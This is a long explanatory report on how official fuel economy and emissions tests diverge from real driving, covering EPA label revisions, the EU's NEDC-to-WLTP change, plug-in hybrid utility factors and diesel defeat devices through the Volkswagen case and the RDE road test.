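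Honda also argued more broadly that the three added tests were so extreme that using them to estimate ordinary driving could be worse than assuming all cars respond alike, and that the method might penalize efficient technology. EPA replied that Honda had supplied no data for this, and that a test at 20 °F improved its estimates of fuel use at 50 °F. It agreed that some hybrids' ratings would fall more than other cars' ratings, but said the old method had wrongly assumed that hybrids' engines always switched off on the road as they did in the test.

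### One car under both methods

Carmakers ran the three added tests on far fewer vehicles than they ran the city and highway tests on. To give them time to expand their laboratories, the EPA let them use a simpler "mpg-based" formula for model years 2008 to 2010. EPA staff had applied the five-test method to 615 vehicles and fitted a curve to the results. A carmaker could use the curve to convert a vehicle's city or highway result into the label figure, without running any new tests. The percentage deduction is larger for more efficient vehicles, because the same amount of extra fuel is a larger share of the fuel they use.

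For a car that scores between 20 and 30 mpg on the city test, the curve takes off 20 to 22%. For one that scores between 25 and 35 mpg on the highway test, it takes off about 28%. A car with results of 25 and 30 mpg would have these labels:

| | Test result | 1984 method | 2006 method, mpg-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 25 mpg | 25 × 0.90 = 22.5 mpg | 19.5 to 20.0 mpg |
| Highway | 30 mpg | 30 × 0.78 = 23.4 mpg | 30 × 0.72 = 21.6 mpg |

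For the same car driven 10,000 miles in the city, the old label implied 444 gallons of petrol and the new one implies 500 to 513.

This example is close to the average. The EPA expected the new labels to lower city figures by about 12% and highway figures by about 8%, and to lower city figures for hybrids by 20 to 30%. The revision seems to have worked. Automotive Fleet, a trade magazine, reported that a later Consumer Reports analysis found the labels more accurate than in 2005, when they had been off by an average of 3.3 mpg, or about 10%.

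After a three-year phase-in, the EPA required the five-test method from model year 2011, though carmakers could keep using the curve for vehicles where the two methods gave similar results. The revised method never applied to the fuel economy standards. The 1975 law that created those standards requires the EPA to measure passenger cars with the procedures of that year, or with others that give comparable results. The EPA could therefore correct the figure that buyers see, but only Congress could change the basis of the figure used to determine whether a carmaker complies with the standards.

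### The promise to re-evaluate

The EPA said in the 2006 rule that it was "committed to evaluating the 5-cycle method every several years", and gave five years as an example. It would check whether the method still reflected vehicle technology, driving patterns and any new data on mileage. It also said it would update the mpg-based curve from time to time through guidance, which is much quicker to issue than a new rule.

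Updating the curve can account for changes in cars but not in driving, because the curve is based on the weights in the five-test formula. To revise those weights, the EPA would need another survey of how Americans drive. Mileage records alone could show that the estimates had become wrong, but not how to correct them. The rule invited outsiders to collect mileage data and offered them technical advice. But it set no firm date for an evaluation, so its promise of one had much the same weakness as the plan for annual updates in the early 1980s.

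EPA and NHTSA's *Revisions and Additions to Motor Vehicle Fuel Economy Label* (2011) changed the label again, setting new requirements for the window sticker from model year 2013. The new design made it easier to compare the energy use and cost of different technologies. EPA's *History of Fuel Economy Labeling* lists this as the most recent update. Redesigning the label does not evaluate the method behind it, and it is unclear whether the EPA has completed any of the scheduled evaluations. On a five-year schedule, the fourth would fall due in December 2026.

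### Correcting a car or correcting the test

The EPA can act faster when only one carmaker has made the error. In November 2012 Hyundai and Kia lowered the fuel economy figures on 13 models after the EPA's own tests gave lower results than the companies had reported. Edmunds' *Here's Why Real-World MPG Doesn't Match EPA Ratings* described the scale as unprecedented, since the agency had ordered only two such corrections in the previous decade, each for a single model. The companies agreed in 2014 to pay a $100 million civil penalty.

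The EPA found that error by running the existing test again, which could not have revealed the gaps that led to the 1984 and 2006 rules. Hyundai and Kia had to correct their own labels, while the two rules lowered the figures of every carmaker, including those that had followed the procedure exactly.

Ford's C-Max hybrid falls between these cases. In August 2013, less than a year after the car went on sale, Ford cut its combined figure from 47 to 43 mpg. Ford had taken the original figure from tests of the Fusion hybrid, which the EPA's rules allowed because the two cars shared an engine and transmission and were in the same weight class. But the C-Max was less aerodynamic, so it used more fuel at speed. The new label corrected the C-Max's figure but did not change the rule that had let Ford use the Fusion's result.

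## Tuning cars to the test: European fuel consumption and CO2 figures

American fuel economy labels were wrong mostly because the tests left out ordinary driving. European figures had the same weakness, but more of their error came from how carmakers prepared cars for the test, usually within the rules. Carmakers had more reason to do this from 2009, when the EU set binding CO2 targets with financial penalties. The targets relied on the NEDC, a test that legislators had last amended in the 1990s, when a car's CO2 result had little effect on its maker's profits.

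### A gap that grew fivefold

In April 2012 the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, compared official CO2 figures with the fuel records of 28,000 cars on Spritmonitor.de, a German website where drivers log their refuelling. Fuel records can be used to estimate CO2 emissions because the emissions are proportional to fuel consumption. Cars built in 2001 emitted about 7% more on the road than in the test, and cars built in 2010 emitted 21% more.

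The ICCT then updated the estimate almost every year in its *From Laboratory to Road* reports. Using data on half a million vehicles, Mock, Tietge and colleagues (2014) put the gap at 8% for 2001 and 38% for 2013. Tietge, Mock and colleagues (2017) reported 42% for 2016, using data on 1.1 million cars in eight countries. The gap then stopped growing, and Tietge, Díaz and colleagues (2019) found 39% for 2017 and suggested several reasons. Carmakers had already met their 2015 target, they may have launched fewer new models just before the test changed, and they may have run out of flexibilities to exploit.

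None of the data came from a random sample. People who log their fuel may drive more economically than others, or may have signed up because their car disappointed them. Records from fuel cards and leasing firms covered company cars, whose drivers rarely pay for their own fuel. The gap for those cars was 45% in 2016, compared with 39% for private cars. Magazines and motoring clubs tested only a few dozen or a few hundred cars a year. The gap followed the same trend in every source, but its size is less certain. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026), which uses only Spritmonitor records, reports a gap of 4% for 2001 and a peak of 37% for 2016.

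Driving varies, so no official figure can be right for everyone, but this common objection does not explain why the gap grew. The Spanish website km77 had one man drive every test car over roughly the same 500 km route, smoothly and with the air conditioning off, and the gap it measured still rose from 37% in 2010 to 47% in 2014. On Spritmonitor, drivers who described their style as economical had a gap about nine percentage points smaller than those who called it balanced, but by 2014 even the economical drivers' fuel consumption was 29% above the official figure.

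The gap could also have grown because the same excess is a larger percentage of a smaller official figure. In 2001 the average excess was 15 grams per kilometre (g/km) on an official 178 g/km, or 8%. If the excess had stayed at 15 g/km while the official average fell to 123 g/km, the gap in 2014 would have been 12%, but the gap in the Spritmonitor data was 37%.

As a result, most of the official reduction in new cars' CO2 emissions did not happen on the road. The official average fell by 30% between 2001 and 2017, while the ICCT's estimate of the real average fell by 10%.

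### How carmakers lowered the figure

Carmakers' first opportunity was the coast down, which determines the resistance, or road load, set on the laboratory's rollers. Kadijk and Ligterink repeated it for the Dutch research institute TNO in *Road load determination of passenger cars* (2012), using eight cars, mostly from a rental fleet, with tyres at the recommended pressure. The road load of the six newest cars was on average 37% higher than the manufacturers' figures. For older versions of two of the same models it was 19% higher, so manufacturers seem to have got better at getting low figures from the procedure within a few years.

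The way the difference varied with speed suggests how they did it. Road load follows the formula F = a + bv + cv², where v is the car's speed. The constant a comes mostly from rolling resistance, and the last term mostly from air drag. In an example from Kadijk and Ligterink, a is 114 newtons, and the total force is 133 newtons at 20 km/h and 565 at 120 km/h. Taking 30 newtons off a, for instance with harder tyres, would lower the force by 23% at 20 km/h but by only 5% at 120 km/h. The TNO cars showed a nearly constant extra force at every speed, as a change in a would produce. This points to tyres, bearings, brakes and wheel alignment, or to the slope and surface of the track, rather than to the shape of the car.

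The researchers then ran five of the cars through the NEDC in a laboratory. Even with the manufacturers' own road load settings, the cars emitted 12% more CO2 than the manufacturers had declared. With realistic settings they emitted 23% more, so a car with an official figure of 130 g/km would emit about 160.

The rules for the roller test offered further savings:

- The driver could deviate from the prescribed speed by 2 km/h.
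- The laboratory could be as warm as 30 °C, which reduces friction in a cold engine.
- No rule said how full the battery should be, and a full one spares the engine the work of recharging it.
- The manufacturer could declare a CO2 figure up to 4% below the measured one.

Regulators had meant such tolerances to absorb random variation, which would roughly cancel out over many tests. A carmaker that always chose the favourable end of the range could lower its official figures without improving its cars. This put pressure on competitors, since a company that tested its cars realistically had to spend more on technology to reach the same figure.

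Special preparation is easier to detect than tuning of the design itself, because another laboratory can test the same model without the preparation. When TNO (2016) independently followed the official NEDC procedure, CO2 emissions were 20 g/km above the official figures, before adding the effects of road load and vehicle mass. An authority could therefore have found much of the gap by retesting ordinary production cars. But the Committee on Climate Change (2015), which advises the British government, pointed out that nobody officially rechecked the results under real-world conditions.

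Some technologies, such as stop-start systems and hybrid drives, also saved more fuel in the test than on the road. A stop-start system switches the engine off whenever the car stands still, as it often does in the NEDC. *The WLTP* (Mock, Kühlwein and colleagues, 2014) describes simulations in which hybrids emitted 7 to 8% more CO2 on the newer WLTP cycle than on the NEDC, while conventional cars emitted 5 to 10% less. Both technologies also reduce emissions in real use, so fitting them was gaming only to the extent that carmakers chose them for the test.

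### How much of the gap was gaming

*From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Zacharof and colleagues, 2015) presents estimates by the ICCT and the consultancy Element Energy of what caused the gap in 2014.

| Source of the gap in 2014 | Share | Main explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Road load measurement | About a quarter | Gaming |
| Roller test | More than half | Mostly gaming |
| Technology that saves more in the test | About a tenth | Difference between the cycle and real driving |
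| Air conditioning and other equipment | About a tenth | Omitted from the test |

Taken at face value, the estimates imply that about three-quarters of the gap came from flexibilities in the procedure. That is probably too high, because the roller test already differed from real driving in 2002, when the total gap was about 10% and carmakers had barely begun to exploit the road load rules. But even if we subtract all 10 of those percentage points from the flexibilities' share, gaming explains nearly half of the estimated 35-point gap in 2014. The shares are also expert estimates rather than measurements. A later study put road load at more than a third of the gap.

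The TNO experiment suggests that gaming accounts for a large share of the gap between official and real-world figures. It used the same speed pattern as the official test, so the test's gentle acceleration and low speeds cannot explain any of the 23% difference. That difference is about as large as the whole gap on Spritmonitor for cars built in 2011, although the experiment covered only five cars.

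The timing is also consistent with manufacturers tuning cars to the test. The gap for a model tended to jump when the manufacturer redesigned the car, and it grew faster after 2007, as binding targets approached. In the Netherlands, the gap was especially large for cars with very low official CO2 figures, which were exempt from some taxes. Still, Mock and colleagues stressed in the ICCT's 2014 update that manufacturers appeared to be using flexibilities the rules permitted.

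### Ten years to a new test

A United Nations working group decided to develop the WLTP, the EU's replacement for the NEDC, in 2007, five years before the ICCT's first study, so the new test did not begin as a response to this evidence. The group wanted a test closer to real driving and to spare manufacturers the cost of certifying the same car under different national procedures. It first met in June 2008. Industry representatives made up more than half of those attending the parent committee's meetings, and only two independent campaign or research groups took part. The United States withdrew in 2010 because the EPA was busy with its own greenhouse gas standards.

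The UN's vehicle forum adopted the WLTP in March 2014. The EU had to add its own provisions and did not put the test into law until 2017. The European Commission phased it in for new vehicle types from 1 September 2017 and for all new cars a year later, with an extra year for leftover stock. During the changeover, manufacturers still had to meet CO2 targets expressed in NEDC terms. The targets switched to WLTP figures only in January 2021.

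| Years from | New types, September 2017 | All new cars, September 2018 | CO2 targets, January 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First UN meeting, June 2008 | 9.3 | 10.3 | 12.6 |
| First ICCT study, April 2012 | **5.4** | 6.4 | 8.8 |
| UN adoption, March 2014 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 6.8 |

The revision lag is 5.4 years by the definition used for the American cases. The start date is disputable because a Swiss motoring club had been comparing official and real fuel consumption since 1996. Counting from official acknowledgement would make the lag look very short, since SAM, which advises the Commission, did not describe the gap between official and real consumption as "significant and growing" until 2016.

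The 5.4 years also understate how long the EU took to revise the test, because the work was already well under way when the evidence appeared. If regulators had started in April 2012 and taken as long as the UN and the EU did, the first cars would have faced the new test in mid-2021.

### What the WLTP changed

The WLTP uses a longer and less regular test cycle than the NEDC, and it also specifies many details that the NEDC rules had left open.

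| | NEDC | WLTP |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 11.0 km | 23.3 km |
| Time at constant speed | 40% | 4% |
| Strongest acceleration | 1.04 m/s² | 1.67 m/s² |
| Gear changes, manual cars | Fixed for all cars | Calculated for each vehicle |
| Tyre pressure for the coast down | Not defined | As specified for the car |
| Wheel alignment | Adjustment not defined | As in production |
| Brakes | Not defined | No manual adjustment |
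| Battery | Charge not defined | No charging before the test |
| Test mass | Empty car plus 100 kg | Also includes optional equipment and a payload |

The new speed pattern had little effect on CO2. The German motoring club ADAC tested 378 cars on both cycles. After the ICCT corrected the results for engine temperature and air conditioning, petrol cars emitted about 3% less on the new cycle than on the NEDC, and diesels about 1% less. The higher speeds require more energy, but engines are more efficient under heavier load, and a cold start affects the average less in a longer test.

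Closing the loopholes seems to have raised official CO2 figures more than the new test cycle and conditions did. In 2014, Mock and colleagues calculated that the new cycle, the higher test mass and a cooler starting temperature would together raise official CO2 by only 5 to 7%. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Dornoff, Valverde Morales and Tietge, 2024) used a Commission conversion factor of 1.21 for 2022 cars, meaning WLTP figures were 21% higher than their NEDC equivalents. The tighter procedure probably explains much of the difference.

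Official figures became more realistic. Among German cars built in 2018, Dornoff and colleagues found a gap between official and real-world figures of 32.7% for cars rated under NEDC and 7.7% for those rated under WLTP. By 2022 the WLTP gap had grown to 14.1%.

### Inflated results during the changeover

The changeover gave carmakers a reason to game the test in the opposite direction. The Commission had proposed CO2 targets for 2025 and 2030 as cuts of 15% and 30% from the 2021 level, which would depend on WLTP results. Until then, compliance depended on NEDC figures. A high WLTP result would therefore do a manufacturer little harm at first and make its later targets easier to meet.

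The Commission's Joint Research Centre found signs that this was happening. The campaign group Transport & Environment (T&E) made the evidence public on 25 July 2018 by releasing internal Commission documents, according to Agence Europe's *'Dieselgate'*. T&E's *European Commission finds evidence of car industry manipulating WLTP tests* reports that the commissioners for industry and climate had sent it to the Austrian presidency of the EU and to leading members of the European Parliament. Carmakers had switched off stop-start systems, begun tests with depleted batteries and adjusted gear changes, all of which raise fuel consumption. They had also declared higher CO2 figures than they had measured. Manufacturers denied any trickery.

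T&E's *Documents reveal* gives the example of a car that would emit 100 g/km in a proper WLTP test. Manipulating the test adds 5%, and declaring more than the measured result adds another 4.5%, which gives an official figure of about 110 g/km. The 15% cut planned for 2025 would then set a target of 93.5 g/km, only 6.5% below the car's true starting level. The inflation would have removed more than half of the planned reduction.

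The European Commission responded quickly. It amended the main WLTP rules in November 2018. On 18 December, less than five months after the disclosure, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2043* (2018) clarified the test conditions and provided for monitoring of type-approval data. The Commission could adopt these measures without a new act of Parliament, and it was correcting details of an existing test rather than designing a new one. It also acted before 2021, when the inflated figures would have become the baseline.

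It is unclear how much inflation the amendments prevented. The growth in the WLTP gap after 2018 may partly reflect the end of this inflation, because inflated test results make the gap look too small. From 2021 carmakers again had a reason to want low figures.

### A fuel meter in every new car

The amendments of November 2018 also made on-board fuel consumption meters compulsory in all new cars from January 2021. The meter records how much fuel a car has used and how far it has driven over its lifetime. Garages collect the data during repairs and maintenance, some cars send it wirelessly, and since 2023 inspectors have also collected it at periodic inspections if the owner agrees. Manufacturers and governments pass the data to the Commission, and the European Environment Agency publishes it.

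Agence Europe's *CO2 emissions from cars around 20% higher in real-life conditions* reported the Commission's first results in March 2024. Petrol cars registered in 2021 emitted 23.7% more CO2 than their WLTP figures, and diesel cars 18.1% more. Díaz and colleagues later analysed a much larger set of the agency's data, covering about 7.8 million cars. They weighted the results to match new registrations and separated out plug-in hybrids, which can drive on electricity from the grid.

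| Year of registration | Gap, petrol and diesel cars, including ordinary hybrids | Share of these cars in the data | Gap, plug-in hybrids | Share of plug-in hybrids in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18% | 41% | 265% | 54% |
| 2022 | 18% | 32% | 323% | 38% |
| 2023 | 19% | 13% | 401% | 16% |

The 2023 figures are the least certain because fewer of those cars had been to a garage, and expensive models that transmit their data wirelessly may have been overrepresented. Without weighting, the 2023 gap for ordinary cars would have been about 23%.

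When the ICCT published its 14% estimate in 2024, the carmakers' association ACEA told Euractiv that the Spritmonitor data were "not fully representative" and that the meters were the only official source (*Car emissions 14% higher than advertised by manufacturers, study finds*). ACEA was right that the data were unrepresentative, but they made the gap look smaller, which favoured carmakers. For 2021 to 2023, Díaz and colleagues calculated a gap of only 11 to 12% from Spritmonitor, compared with 18 to 19% from the meters. One likely reason is that Spritmonitor contains few company cars.

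The gap under the new test has nevertheless been smaller than the ICCT feared. In 2015 it expected a WLTP gap of about 23% in 2020 and 31% in 2025, but the gap measured by the meters was 19% for 2023 cars. The official figures still overstate progress, however. Between 2018 and 2023, official emissions from new cars with engines fell by 16%, while estimated real emissions fell by 1%.

Meters let regulators correct for a gap without first designing a new test. EU law requires the Commission to assess by 2026 whether it could adjust each manufacturer's CO2 result for real-world performance from 2030. The ICCT has proposed lowering a manufacturer's future targets in proportion to any growth in its gap, and argues that the data would allow this from 2027. A manufacturer would then gain nothing from new ways of lowering only its test result. But the proposal would leave the existing gap in place,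 because it penalizes only growth.

### The electric share of plug-in hybrids

A plug-in hybrid's official CO2 figure depends heavily on its "utility factor", the share of driving that regulators assume it does while drawing on its battery. The laboratory tests the car once in this mode and once after the battery has run down, and the utility factor determines how much each result counts.

Regulators assumed that plug-in hybrids run on electricity far more than they do. T&E's analysis of the meter data found an electric share of about 27%, compared with the official 84% or so, according to Particle.news' *Plug-In Hybrids Emit Nearly Five Times Official Levels, Major EU Study Finds*. A car that emits 150 g/km on its engine and nothing on its battery would average 24 g/km with an electric share of 84%, but about 110 g/km with a share of 27%. Real emissions are even higher, partly because the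 engine often starts in electric mode. The T&E report *Smoke screen* estimates that the engine supplies power for almost a third of the distance driven in that mode.

This documented gap can arise without any gaming of the laboratory test, because drivers charge their cars less often than the formula assumes. Every manufacturer benefits from the low official figure. Carmakers have argued that customers drive more in electric mode than critics suggest, but the meters record actual fuel use.

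Evidence of the problem dates from at least 2015. Tietge and colleagues cited two studies from that year in the ICCT's 2019 update, when they proposed using the future fuel meters to revise the utility factor. From 2020 onwards, researchers using driver surveys and company car records found real emissions three to five times the WLTP figures. The EU changed the formula in 2025 and scheduled another correction for 2027, according to New Mobility News (2026). The first revision came about ten years after the 2015 studies and about five years after the first evidence on WLTP figures. Changing the assumed share does not require a new test cycle or laboratory equipment, so technical difficulty is unlikely to explain the delay.

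The gap has continued to widen. In September 2026, *Plug-in hybrids emit SIX TIMES more CO2 than official EU tests claim* (Alvarez, 2026) reported T&E's analysis of meter data from 220,000 cars. The cars emitted an average of 145 g/km of CO2, against an official 24 g/km, and were only 14% cleaner than conventional petrol cars. The data are from 2024, before the first change to the formula, so they do not show how well that change worked.

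The next correction is in dispute. The European Parliament was renegotiating the CO2 targets in June 2026, and a preliminary draft proposed suspending future corrections to the utility factor. In September carmakers were still pressing the EU to scrap the rules, according to T&E's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*. If the correction planned for 2027 and 2028 goes ahead, T&E expects plug-in hybrids' real emissions to exceed the official figures by 18%, about the same gap as for ordinary petrol and diesel cars.

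## Cars that behave differently when tested: diesel emissions in Europe

Carmakers lowered their official CO2 figures partly by preparing cars carefully for the test. With nitrogen oxides (NOx), much of the problem was that the cars themselves behaved differently when tested. A computer controls the equipment that cleans a diesel car's exhaust, and several carmakers programmed the computer so that the equipment worked well in test conditions and much less well outside them. Most diesel cars therefore met the EU's NOx limits in the laboratory but exceeded them several times over on the road.

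A diesel engine burns fuel efficiently at high temperatures, which keeps CO2 and soot down but produces more NOx. Gieseke and Gerbrandy (2017), in *Report on the inquiry into emission measurements in the automotive sector*, which they wrote for a European Parliament committee, describe the main technologies for reducing it:

- Exhaust gas recirculation (EGR) mixes some exhaust with the fresh air, which lowers the peak temperature in the engine but produces more soot.
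- Selective catalytic reduction turns NOx into nitrogen and water. It needs ammonia, usually from a tank of urea solution that someone has to refill.
- A lean NOx trap holds NOx in a ceramic and has to clean itself at intervals, which uses extra fuel.

A carmaker can save fuel and urea and reduce wear by running this equipment less. The NOx limit for diesel cars was 180 milligrams per kilometre (mg/km) under the Euro 5 standard and is 80 mg/km under Euro 6. Experts told the inquiry that a combination of these technologies could have met the Euro 6 limit in real driving from the day it took effect. Carmakers were already selling diesels in the United States, where the limit was 44 mg/km.

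### What counts as a defeat device

The EU regulation that set these limits in 2007 defines a defeat device as any element of a car's design that meets three conditions:

- It senses temperature, vehicle speed, engine speed, gear or any other parameter.
- It does so for the purpose of switching on, adjusting, delaying or switching off part of the emission control system.
- It makes that system less effective in conditions that one can reasonably expect in normal use.

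The regulation bans defeat devices, with three exceptions. A carmaker may use one to protect the engine from damage or accident and keep the vehicle safe to operate. It may also use one that works only while the engine is starting, or one that operates under conditions the official test substantially includes.

A car is allowed to recognise a test, but not to use that information to reduce emission control outside the test. Almost every engine computer senses temperature and speed, so most disputes have been about what a function is for and the exception for engine protection. Every carmaker that answered the inquiry's questionnaire said it relied on the exceptions. The Commission was supposed to adopt detailed requirements for using them, but its 2008 implementing rules contained none.

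### Thermal windows

The hardest cases involve emission control that depends on the outside temperature. The official test took place at 20 to 30 °C, and some carmakers reduced or switched off emission control outside a "thermal window" close to that range. Some cars did this at any temperature below 17 °C. Much of Europe is colder than that for most of the year. American tests cover temperatures from −7 to 35 °C.

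Carmakers argued in their defence that cold air causes trouble for EGR. Soot and condensation can clog the valve or the cooler, and the engine may then emit more of other pollutants. Experts at the inquiry accepted this, but said carmakers could quickly have taken further technical measures to keep EGR working down to about 0 °C. They saw no such excuse for switching off the catalyst or the NOx trap, because the outside temperature doesn't affect either once the exhaust is hot enough. After 2015 several carmakers widened their thermal windows considerably with existing technology, which suggests that the narrow ones had not been necessary.

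A road test can't show whether a particular thermal window is illegal. Suppose two cars cut back EGR at 10 °C, one because its valve would clog and the other because its maker wanted to save fuel. Both would show the same rise in NOx. Investigators have to look in the software and the company's records to find out why the engineers chose that temperature.

Other patterns are harder to explain innocently. Some cars reduced emission control about 20 minutes after the engine started, which is roughly how long the official test lasts. Many emitted more NOx on the test cycle with a warm engine than with the cold engine the test prescribes. The EPA told the inquiry that this was one reason it began to question Volkswagen.

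European courts have disagreed about when tuning a car's emission control counts as cheating. In July 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a thermal window of 15 to 33 °C was a defeat device, and that a carmaker can't justify a device as engine protection if it would have to operate for most of the year. In July 2026 a judge in London took a narrower view, in a case that about 1.6 million owners had brought against Mercedes, Ford, Renault, Nissan and Peugeot-Citroën. According to the High Court's *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), the owners had to show that a device senses the conditions of the test, or their boundary, and that its purpose is to make emission control work better during a test. Showing that emission control became less effective outside the test was not enough.

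On that reading, most of the owners' case failed. Transport Topics' *Carmakers defeat most allegations in U.K. dieselgate case* reported that two of 38 allegations succeeded. Leigh Day (2026), a law firm on the owners' side, said the court found illegal devices in three of the 20 cars it examined. The judge added that most allegations would also have failed under a broader definition, but more would have succeeded, including at least one against each lead manufacturer. She also found the available tests hard to interpret because none isolated the effect of a single software setting in a fully satisfactory way.

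The judgment may not be final. Claims Journal's *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers* (2026) reported that the High Court refused the owners permission to appeal in October, and Leigh Day said the lawyers intended to ask the Court of Appeal directly. But both sides agreed at trial that the cars did not have to meet the NOx limits outside the official test. For cars of that generation, a court could punish the use of a defeat device, but making the limits apply on the road required a new test.

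### Warnings before Volkswagen

Defeat devices were already known in Europe. In 1995 General Motors agreed to spend about $45 million to settle American charges involving 470,000 Cadillacs, whose devices had raised carbon monoxide emissions to as much as three times the legal limit. Seven makers of lorry engines settled a similar case in 1998, and the EU responded to the American cases with its own ban on defeat devices.

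In November 1998 the campaign group Transport & Environment (T&E) published *Cycle Beating and the EU Test Cycle for Cars*, a study by Per Kågeson, a Swedish transport economist and the group's former president. The study used measurements from the Swedish laboratory Rototest, in which some models emitted high levels of carbon monoxide, hydrocarbons and ammonia when the engine worked harder than the official cycle required. Kågeson concluded that carmakers were engaged in "a considerable amount of cycle-beating".

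A draft EU directive would let the authorities add randomly chosen operating points to the 13 fixed ones in the standard emissions test for lorry engines. Kågeson proposed a similar addition to the car test, so that engineers could no longer know in advance where emissions would count. The EU did not adopt his proposal. According to Transport & Environment's *T&E first highlighted test manipulation 17 years ago*, the group's press release singled out the Ford Mondeo, which had been voted car of the year, and Ford threatened to sue but never did.

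Kågeson's paper is evidence that the test was too predictable, but it was not about NOx from diesels. Signs of the diesel NOx problem date from 2004 and 2005, when the Commission was preparing the Euro 5 and 6 limits. Two former commissioners told the inquiry that the Commission already knew diesel cars emitted much more NOx on the road than in the laboratory. A more realistic cycle called Artemis existed, but researchers had designed it to estimate national emissions, and it would have needed changes before regulators could use it for type approval. Legislators gave priority to cutting soot, which causes cancer. They kept the old test and told the Commission to revise it if it no longer reflected real emissions. In a recital to the regulation, they also suggested considering portable emissions measurement systems (PEMS), which measure a car's exhaust as it drives on the road.

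The Commission's Joint Research Centre began testing cars with PEMS in 2007 and published its first results that year. By the time the programme ended in 2010, it had found that diesel cars' NOx emissions on the road averaged two to four times the legal limit and reached 14 times the limit over short stretches of a drive. The cars tested were built to three successive standards, so the problem was not confined to one generation.

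The gap between NOx emissions on the road and the legal limits had widened because the limits fell while emissions stayed roughly constant for about 15 years. A car emitting 480 mg/km, for example, would be at 2.7 times the Euro 5 limit but six times the Euro 6 limit. This mattered for public health because road traffic produced about 60% of the nitrogen dioxide, one of the nitrogen oxides, in the urban areas that broke EU air quality standards.

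### How the known gap hid the cheating

Few people in Europe suspected that any of this was illegal. Almost everyone who gave evidence to the inquiry had attributed the gap between test and road emissions to an unrealistic test cycle and to carmakers optimising their cars for it. Both explanations were true, but they helped hide the cheating because people could use them to explain any high reading on the road.

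Some officials came close to uncovering the cheating in April 2012, when a Joint Research Centre employee emailed colleagues about a diesel car that met its emissions limits only between 20 and 30 °C. The car also had a "memory effect": the starting temperature affected how the engine behaved for at least 20 minutes. An official in the Commission's industry department replied that this was "a clear case of 'hard' cycle beating". Nobody followed it up, and the heads of the department later said they had not known about the email.

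In 2013 the research centre published a report that mentioned the possible use of "defeat strategies". The European Commission's *Follow up to the European Parliament resolution of 4 April 2017* maintained that its reports had provided no concrete evidence of defeat devices. However, before September 2015 no national authority ran any test other than the official cycle when approving cars, or otherwise searched for defeat devices. Since the American cases, the rules for lorries had required makers to disclose their emission strategies. Commission witnesses said they had not extended this requirement to cars because they thought defeat devices would be too expensive for carmakers to develop.

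The discovery came from the United States. In May 2014 researchers at West Virginia University, working for the ICCT, reported that two Volkswagen diesels emitted up to 35 times the American NOx limit on the road. The EPA and California's regulator opened an investigation the same month. That December Volkswagen recalled nearly 500,000 cars, saying this would fix the problem, but California retested the cars and was not satisfied. Both regulators then pressed the company to explain how its emission control worked, and on 3 September 2015 its executives admitted that software in the cars recognised the official test and changed the NOx emissions. The EPA made the case public on 18 September, and in October Volkswagen said it would recall 8.5 million cars in Europe.

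American regulators therefore took 16 months to get from a published measurement to an admission. They had the power to demand an explanation for a suspicious result, and they used it. Their instruments were no better than the Europeans', since the Joint Research Centre had used PEMS on cars for years. Experts told the inquiry that routinely searching the software would be impractical because it is so complex.

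Several European governments then tested cars outside the official cycle. In the French programme, only four of 52 vehicles met their limits outside the laboratory. The Dutch authority found unusual behaviour in 16 of 30 vehicles and a possible illegal device in one, a Volkswagen. The authorities mostly accepted the carmakers' claims that this behaviour protected the engine. The European Parliament's *Inquiry into emission measurements in the automotive sector* (2017) criticised governments for this. It concluded that most diesel vehicles seemed to use defeat strategies and that member states had imposed no penalties and withdrawn no approvals.

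### From the workshop to the road test

The EU had begun work on a road test well before Volkswagen's admission. On 23 November 2010 the Joint Research Centre presented its results at a workshop with governments and industry, reporting that PEMS was accurate enough to base a new rule on. Participants concluded that a test should be ready for adoption by the end of 2012. In January 2011 the Commission set up a working group to develop what became the real driving emissions (RDE) test.

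The group considered several methods besides PEMS. One was to keep testing in the laboratory but assemble a new cycle at random each time, which would have been closer to Kågeson's idea. The group chose PEMS in February 2013. In the resulting test, the car carries the equipment on public roads, where the speeds, traffic and weather differ every time.

The legislation came in four packages. One sets out the procedure, another the NOx limits, and a third covers particles and cold starts. The fourth extends road testing to cars already in use and lets independent laboratories take part. Each package needed a qualified majority of national governments in a technical committee.

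| Step | Original plan | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of method | February 2012 | February 2013 |
| Draft of the procedure complete | September 2013 | November 2014 |
| Committee approves the procedure | End of 2012 | 19 May 2015 |
| Committee approves the NOx limits | Not dated separately | 28 October 2015 |
| Limits apply to new types | 2014 | September 2017 |
| Limits apply to all new cars | 2015 | September 2019 |

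Approval appears to precede drafting because the planned dates come from two separate plans. The workshop's target of the end of 2012 slipped within months, once the working group drew up its own timetable.

The most important change to the schedule was deliberate. In November 2012 the Commission proposed that carmakers should only have to record and report their road emissions from 2014, with binding limits to follow at most three years later. It argued that carmakers would have to redesign their diesels substantially. Governments endorsed the plan that December, and the limits took effect three years after the original date. The disputes of 2013 to 2015 hardly changed when the road test began, but they affected how strict it was.

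The revision lag depends heavily on the start date. The table takes January 2005 as the midpoint of the period when evidence on diesels emerged.

| Years from | New types, September 2017 | All new cars, September 2019 | Tighter limit for all new cars, January 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kågeson's paper, November 1998 | 18.8 | 20.8 | 22.2 |
| Evidence on diesel NOx, about January 2005 | **12.7** | 14.7 | 16.0 |
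| Joint Research Centre workshop, November 2010 | 6.8 | 8.8 | 10.1 |
| EPA's notice to Volkswagen, September 2015 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 5.3 |

For the gap in diesel NOx, the lag was about 13 years, counted from 2004, when researchers began publishing evidence of it. Counting from 1998 is reasonable only for a different flaw, the predictability of the test, for which the lag was almost 19 years. Counting from the Volkswagen case gives two years, which makes the revision look fastest but is the least meaningful figure, because the working group had already existed for more than four and a half years by then. The case therefore doesn't show that a scandal can produce a new test from nothing in two years.

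About six of the 13 years passed before the working group first met, and another five before the NOx limits became law in April 2016. The limits began to apply less than a year and a half later.

### A limit of 80 that allowed 168

The new test allowed cars to emit more than the 80 mg/km limit on the road. The committee multiplied the limit by a "conformity factor" of 2.1 in the first stage and 1.5 in the second, which permitted 168 mg/km for new types from September 2017 and 120 mg/km from January 2020.

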